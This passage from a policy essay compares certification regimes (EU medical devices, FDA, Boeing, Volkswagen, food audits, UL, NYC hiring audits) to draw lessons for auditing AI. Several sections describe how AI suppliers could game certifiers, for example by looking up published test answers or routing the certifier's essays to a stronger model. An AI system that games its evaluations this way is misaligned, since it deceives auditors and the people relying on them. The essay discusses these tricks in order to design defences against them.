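The study could not attribute the gap to the use of private certifiers, even if regulation caused all of it. American law required reasonable assurance that a high-risk device was effective, while European law required that it be safe and perform as the manufacturer intended. A public agency applying the European rules might have approved the same devices. The study therefore gives more support to the view that lower requirements let through more faulty products than to the view that notified bodies applied those requirements badly.

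The researchers classed 75 devices as major innovations and found that companies had published the main trial results for only 37 of them. For the other 38, doctors had to trust an assessment they could not read.

### The cost of stricter certification

Europe then raised its requirements, and certifiers could not keep up. In January 2023 the Commission counted 22,793 certificates issued under the old device laws, more than 17,000 of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates under the new regulation by October 2022 and expected to reach about 7,000 by May 2024. Manufacturers that MedTech Europe surveyed in 2022 reported waiting 13 to 18 months on average for a certificate.

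Legislators responded by giving older devices more time, and the European Commission sets out the new deadlines in COM(2025) 1023. Older medical devices that meet certain conditions can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Legislators had to extend the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice, and the last one is the end of 2029. Breast implants have the 2027 deadline, so some that were certified under the 1993 law, as PIP's were, can still be on sale more than 17 years after the scandal.

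Under the old law, many companies placed their medical software in class I and assessed it themselves. The new regulation moved much of it into classes that require a notified body. A company that had declared its product compliant before May 2021 can have until the end of 2028 to get a certificate, provided it applied to a notified body in time and does not significantly change the product's design or purpose. A hospital that sees a CE mark on older software therefore cannot assume that a notified body has finished assessing it.

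According to the Commission's evaluation, the problems reinforced one another. States were slow to appoint notified bodies, so there were too few. National authorities supervised them differently, so notified bodies judged similar products differently. Manufacturers then could not predict what clinical evidence an assessor would want, and incomplete evidence lengthened assessments. The evaluation also found that breakthrough products and devices for rare conditions had no suitable route. These are the products a company is most likely to withdraw if a new certificate costs more than the device earns.

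The evaluation concluded that devices had become safer, but it acknowledged that uneven clinical evidence makes it hard to show that the regulation has met its safety objectives. The costs are easier to document than the benefits, because companies know what they paid but nobody can count the patients who avoided a bad implant.

Businesses and their associations also submitted most of the responses to the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025. Of the 427 responses, 199 came from businesses, 61 from their associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The companies' complaints may still be valid, and nine member states also asked for reform. But if the EU extends outside assessment to essay-scoring software, it should expect to hear far more from suppliers than from applicants.

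### Private reviewers at the FDA

The United States has tried a limited version of the European arrangement. Under a 1997 law, a company with a low- or moderate-risk device can ask an accredited private organisation to review its application before the FDA sees it. The company chooses and pays the reviewer and avoids the FDA's application fee. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA has 30 days to decide.

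Reviewers may not handle class III devices, and the programme generally excludes permanent implants and devices that keep patients alive. The FDA publishes a list of eligible device types. A European notified body, by contrast, can certify a heart valve.

Few companies have used the programme, and private reviewers have handled only a small share of applications. This is partly because FDA staff often reviewed the same applications again, so a company could pay a private reviewer and still wait for the agency. In its 2018–2022 fee agreement with industry, the FDA promised to end routine repeat reviews and to improve the training and auditing of reviewers. It issued updated guidance for the programme in November 2024.

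The FDA may have repeated reviews because the private reviews were poor, or because it did not want to depend on anyone else's work. Rechecking a random sample, as was done with Gujarat's pollution auditors, would help show which explanation is right and would cost much less than repeating every review. If the sampled reviews proved sound, the FDA could safely rely on the others.

The FDA has good reason to keep checking outsiders' work in some form. In February 2024 it warned device makers about a rise in unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, some of which had invented results or copied them from applications for other devices. A private reviewer who read only the laboratory's report could easily have accepted those results.

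### Recalls of AI devices

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices that the US FDA had authorised by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6%) had been involved in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

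Recalls were more common among devices for which the researchers found no clinical validation. The usual American route to market, based on substantial equivalence to an existing device, often doesn't require a clinical study. A separate 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine* found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%).

The data cannot establish that more testing before sale prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the 950 devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, perhaps because investors want early launches. They may also be used in more hospitals, where more people can find and report faults. For example, a start-up's X-ray software used in only two hospitals could miss collapsed lungs for years without being recalled.

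Recall rates are a poor measure of which products are safe. Most recalls are voluntary, and a software recall may involve no more than an update, so a recall can be a sign of a conscientious company. The timing of recalls is more informative. If 43% of recalls come in the first year, a certifier that waits 12 months before its first check will arrive after many of the faults have affected patients. For a new AI product, checking its results in the first few hospitals after three months would be more useful than reviewing the original file again.

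### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

In 2009, the US Congress created a large market for certified software by agreeing to pay doctors and hospitals for using electronic health records. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 from Medicare over several years, but only for using software that had passed a certification test. Private bodies authorised by the government ran the tests.

One requirement was that the software identify drugs by standard codes, so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another. To meet it properly, a supplier had to enable its software to retrieve any code from a complete database, but the test used only 16 codes.

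According to the US Department of Justice, the supplier eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into its software. The certifier ran the test, saw the correct codes appear and issued the certificate. Doctors then bought the software and claimed their payments without knowing it did not meet the requirement. The government argued that eClinicalWorks had thereby caused them to submit false claims.

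The department also alleged that the software did not accurately record what users had done and, in some situations, did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous combinations of drugs. It said the software also failed to meet the requirements for moving patients' data to a competitor's product, which made it harder for a dissatisfied doctor to switch.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, noticed problems with eClinicalWorks' software that the certifier had not uncovered. He sued under a law that lets private citizens act on the government's behalf. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay nearly $155 million, without admitting liability, and Delaney received about $30 million of it. The company also had to pay for an independent organisation to oversee its software quality for five years. It had to tell customers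 promptly about safety problems and let them move their data elsewhere without charge.

At least two other suppliers faced similar allegations. Greenway Health paid $57.25 million in 2019 after the department accused it of modifying the software it submitted for testing so that it appeared to use the required medical vocabulary. In 2023 NextGen Healthcare paid $31 million over claims that it had passed the test using an additional product designed only for that purpose. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

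A certifier could easily have defeated the eClinicalWorks method by choosing 16 codes at random on the day of the test. Software that contained only 16 codes out of thousands would have had practically no chance of passing. The random test would also have had a good chance of catching honest mistakes. A product that handled 90% of codes correctly would get all 16 right about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). One that handled 99% correctly would pass about 85% of the time, so a certifier that wanted to find rare errors would need a much larger sample, but a computer can check thousands of codes as easily as 16.

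The same trick would work on AI. If a certifier of essay-scoring software published its 500 test essays, a supplier could store the human scores and have the software look them up. Few companies would be so blatant, but one that trained its model on the published essays would get much the same result and might not realise it. Even random selection would not have exposed a log that failed only in certain situations. Someone who uses the software every day is more likely to notice such a fault, as Delaney's case suggests.

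### What health record certification achieved

Despite these frauds, the certification programme helped move American hospitals from paper to computers in a few years. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the federal payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the share with an electronic record grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

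The government's payments deserve much of the credit, since a certificate alone would probably have persuaded few hospitals to replace their records. But the government needed a way to define what it was paying for. Certification gave suppliers a common list of functions to build, and a small practice with no computer specialist could buy a certified product and know that it would qualify for the payments.

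Certified software often did less well on qualities that were harder to test. Suppliers had to report how they had designed and tested their products for ease of use. Ratwani, Benda and colleagues read the reports of 41 suppliers for *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (2015) and found that 14 had not described their design process as required. Most of the 41 had tested with fewer than the recommended 15 people. All 41 had obtained certification anyway, which suggests that certifiers sometimes checked that a report existed without judging its contents.

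A test run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, gives a better picture of safety. Hospital staff enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients into their own system and record whether it warns them. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, when the systems still failed to respond properly to about a third of the dangerous orders.

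Scores varied widely even between hospitals with the same supplier. Hospitals choose which warnings to switch on, and they turn some off when doctors complain about receiving too many. A certifier that tests the supplier's standard version cannot see those choices. In 2016 Congress required suppliers of certified record software to test how well their products exchange data in the types of settings where those products are sold. That requirement did not cover drug warnings, but a hospital can run a test like Leapfrog's itself. For the X-ray software, it could add old images with known collapsed lungs to the list and measure how soon they reach a radiologist.

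## The record in aviation, cars, food and hiring software

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from six other fields, including aviation, food and consumer products, on how outsiders should check the companies that build the most capable AI models. It concludes that letting companies certify themselves is dangerous, and its main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. But manufacturers' employees have helped to certify American aircraft for decades, and flying is still one of the safest ways to travel. Outside audits can also fail, as when an auditor gave a top rating to a peanut plant whose products later poisoned hundreds of people.

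### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design. Under a programme mandated by Congress, the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company approves many designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and supervises the rest. This lets the agency use engineers it could not afford to hire, but critics see a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America.

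The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added flight control software called MCAS. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

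After an 18-month investigation of the 737 MAX, congressional staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts that Boeing was under pressure to keep to its schedule and cut costs. It expected pilots who did not know about MCAS to cope when it failed, and it withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Brundage and colleagues cite an internal survey of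 the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% reported undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of raising concerns.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing aircraft model. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An independent certifier who saw only what Boeing showed the FAA might well have approved the software too.

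A manufacturer can also influence tests that the government runs. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that when the FAA retested the MAX after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress restricted the delegation of safety-critical work and strengthened protection for whistleblowers, but it kept the delegation system. Pressure on Boeing's unit continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

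The same month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a power the agency had taken back for the MAX in 2019. Boeing and FAA staff were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can compare the results, and should worry if inspectors find noticeably fewer faults in Boeing's weeks than in its own.

### How much certification contributes to air safety

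From February 2009 until January 2025, accidents on scheduled American airlines killed two passengers. Then an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The earlier figure excludes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated those flights, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Certification cannot fully explain aviation's safety record. Airlines in different parts of the world fly the same certified models and have very different accident rates, so pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control must matter a great deal. Accident rates also fell during decades when certification was already compulsory.

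Much of the improvement in aviation safety probably came from studying what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American crashes and publishes the causes, and because it does not certify aircraft, it has no earlier approval to defend. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme for pilots and controllers to report mistakes and near misses. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so it learns about errors that hurt nobody.

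It is hard to say how much credit certification and accident investigation each deserve for aviation safety, because investigators' findings often end up in the certification rules. After a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 in 1996, for example, the FAA changed its requirements for fuel tanks, so manufacturers seeking certification later had to take account of that accident.

Incident data helps only if someone acts on it in time. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's response was in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. That process was evidently too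 slow to prevent the second crash.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the United States, car makers test the emissions of new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds, and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as the wheels turning while nobody steered. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

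The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered the fraud almost by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. Engineers it hired at West Virginia University tested three cars on the road with portable instruments. One of the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, was mostly within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The company confessed in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

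The EPA's test failed because Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve and its cars could tell it apart from ordinary driving. A more independent assessor would not have helped, because the EPA is a public agency and a car maker can't take its business to a more lenient one. The EPA responded by adding tests that car makers could not predict, and the EU began requiring road tests in 2017.

Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They argue that an audit regime must either exclude some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access and intensive testing. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, only the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The Volkswagen case suggests a cheaper option, at least for deception that affects how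 a product performs. The engineers who caught Volkswagen tested ordinary cars in ordinary use and never saw the company's files.

An AI supplier could easily imitate Volkswagen. If the essay software runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could send essays from the certifier's account to a large, expensive model and essays from universities to a cheap one. Evaluators of AI models already face a milder version of this problem. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to weaker models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. A certifier can guard against both by submitting some of its test essays through a customer's account.

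### The peanut plant with a "superior" rating

Large American food companies commonly require their suppliers to pass a private audit. In March 2008 the auditing firm AIB International visited the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated it "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's peanut products had made at least 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths.

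The Peanut Corporation paid for its audit, much as factories in Gujarat paid auditors they had chosen themselves. It knew when the auditor was coming, and the auditor had little experience with peanuts. The company had shipped products after its own tests found salmonella, and some customers received false certificates showing clean results. The FDA had to invoke a bioterrorism law to get the full test records.

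Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it. In this case the second-party audit was better than the third-party one, most likely because the company paying for it wanted to know whether the peanuts were safe. Nestlé would have had to recall its own products if the peanuts were contaminated.

In 2015, a court sentenced the head of the Peanut Corporation to 28 years in prison. Such a severe sentence might deter others, but it evidently does little to deter an executive who expects never to get caught. President Obama had signed a food safety law in January 2011 that created a scheme for accrediting auditors of foreign suppliers. Those auditors must arrive unannounced and immediately tell the FDA about any serious danger to public health.

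Brundage and colleagues draw from food the lesson of "defense in depth", in which several parties test at different stages so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of contaminated batches. If the checks are independent, only 0.8% of those batches (0.2³) will get past all three. But if all three rely on the same false laboratory certificate, they will miss the same batches, and the second and third checks will add nothing. The Peanut Corporation had its own testing, a private auditor and visits from state inspectors, but none of these stopped the shipments.

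Their own example, the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, illustrates the same point. Suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. The usual protein test measured nitrogen, which melamine contains in abundance, so repeating the test at every stage of production would have given the same wrong answer. Similarly, testing the X-ray software on a hospital's own patients adds more protection than reading the provider's file a second time.

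### Insurers, shops and the UL mark

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and often caused fires. Fire insurers paid for its early tests. They lost money whenever a certified product burned down an insured building, so they had good reason to want strict testing. They could also charge more to insure a building with unapproved equipment, or refuse to insure it.

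Manufacturers now pay for UL's testing, but other people still insist on the mark. Local electrical inspectors look for it or an equivalent from another recognised laboratory, and many large retailers will not stock electrical goods without one because they fear fires, returns and lawsuits. No federal law requires a UL mark on a toaster, but a company would struggle to sell toasters without that mark or an equivalent. UL also sends inspectors to factories several times a year, usually without warning, to check that products still match the sample it tested.

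The system can react quickly when the danger is obvious. After a series of hoverboard fires, UL introduced a safety standard in early 2016. Within weeks, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission warned manufacturers and shops that it might seize or recall hoverboards that did not meet the standard.

Brundage and colleagues, one of whom works for UL's commercial arm, report that the mark goes on 22 billion products a year. They conclude that enough demand will eventually produce enough qualified assessors, though it has often taken regulation to get every manufacturer to take part. It is hard to tell how many fires UL has prevented, because wiring, building codes and smoke alarms improved over the same period. UL's history is better evidence about why companies seek a certificate. Its mark became valuable because the people who demanded it would bear the cost of a bad product, which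 was not true of visitors to the websites that carried TRUSTe's seal.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an outside auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

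For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for others. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

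The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that ranks candidates by the software's score needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but treats the score as one of three equal factors does not. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight it gives the score, and the employer does not have to tell anyone whether it decided the law applies.

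Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were surely right. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which might count as a success for the law. But nobody can calculate what share of employers comply without knowing how many the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it also means that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

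Employers had good financial reasons to decide they were exempt. One violation a day at the maximum fine of $1,500 would cost $547,500 a year, but a published audit with a poor ratio could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case that would cost the employer far more. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that figure.

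The published audits also have weaknesses. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

Many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the missing answers could often bring a ratio below 0.8. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives the women a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the software rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.70. For software that scores candidates, the auditor has to report only how many in each group scored above the median. Readers can learn little from that about an employer that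 interviews the top 5%.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, but a rejected candidate cannot tell when an employer has wrongly decided it is exempt. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's official auditor, called the enforcement ineffective. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed, finding only one problem.

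The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring when the design of the law prevents such evidence from appearing. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including closer reviews and demonstrations of the software. It refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm carries out these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

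Enforcement may become stricter. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspectors would help, but they would still have to investigate each employer's hiring process to find out whether it needed an audit.

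### How AI in hospitals and schools compares

The table sets these arrangements beside the EU's rules for AI in medicine and education.

| Field | Incident data | Unannounced checks | Sanctions | Choice of assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Crash investigations; confidential reports of near misses | FAA staff can inspect | Grounding, fines, prosecution | None, but the maker's staff do part of the work |
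| US car emissions | Very little before road tests | Unpredictable tests since 2015 | Recalls, fines, prosecution | None |
| US peanut products, 2008 | Illnesses, traced afterwards | Not by the private auditor | Recalls, prison | Supplier chose |
| Electrical goods with a UL mark | Fires, shocks, recalls | Several factory visits a year | Loss of the mark | Maker chooses |
| New York hiring software | Very few complaints | Not required | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Employer chooses |
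| EU medical AI | Reports of serious incidents | At least once in five years | Loss of certificate, fines | Provider chooses |
| EU education AI | Reports of serious incidents | Not required | Fines, removal from sale | Provider assesses itself |

Hospitals have some of what makes aviation safe. Their staff are trained to report errors, and their records often allow someone to reconstruct what happened. England and Norway have set up independent bodies to investigate failures in patient care, partly modeled on air crash investigators. But a missed collapsed lung is harder to notice than a plane crash, because people can easily mistake the result for bad luck. Radiologists could help by confidentially reporting the software's misses that they catch in time, along with the software version, so that investigators could spot a fault common to several hospitals.

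Insurers could also do for X-ray software what they did for electrical goods, because they pay when a hospital loses a negligence case. They would lose that incentive if their policies excluded AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions. In education, seldom does anyone have a similar financial incentive. A university loses nothing it can measure when it wrongly rejects a good applicant, and the applicant rarely finds out, let alone sues.

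Independent tests like the road tests that caught Volkswagen would be harder to arrange in health or education. Anyone can hire a car, but a researcher usually needs permission from a hospital or university to test the software it uses. Hospitals and universities could insist on contracts that let outsiders run such tests and publish the results.

The essay software is most like New York's hiring tools. Its provider can avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements by deciding that its scores do not materially influence admissions, much as a New York employer can decide that a score was only one factor among several. The EU's exemption is somewhat better because a company must register its claim to it, which will at least let researchers count the claims.
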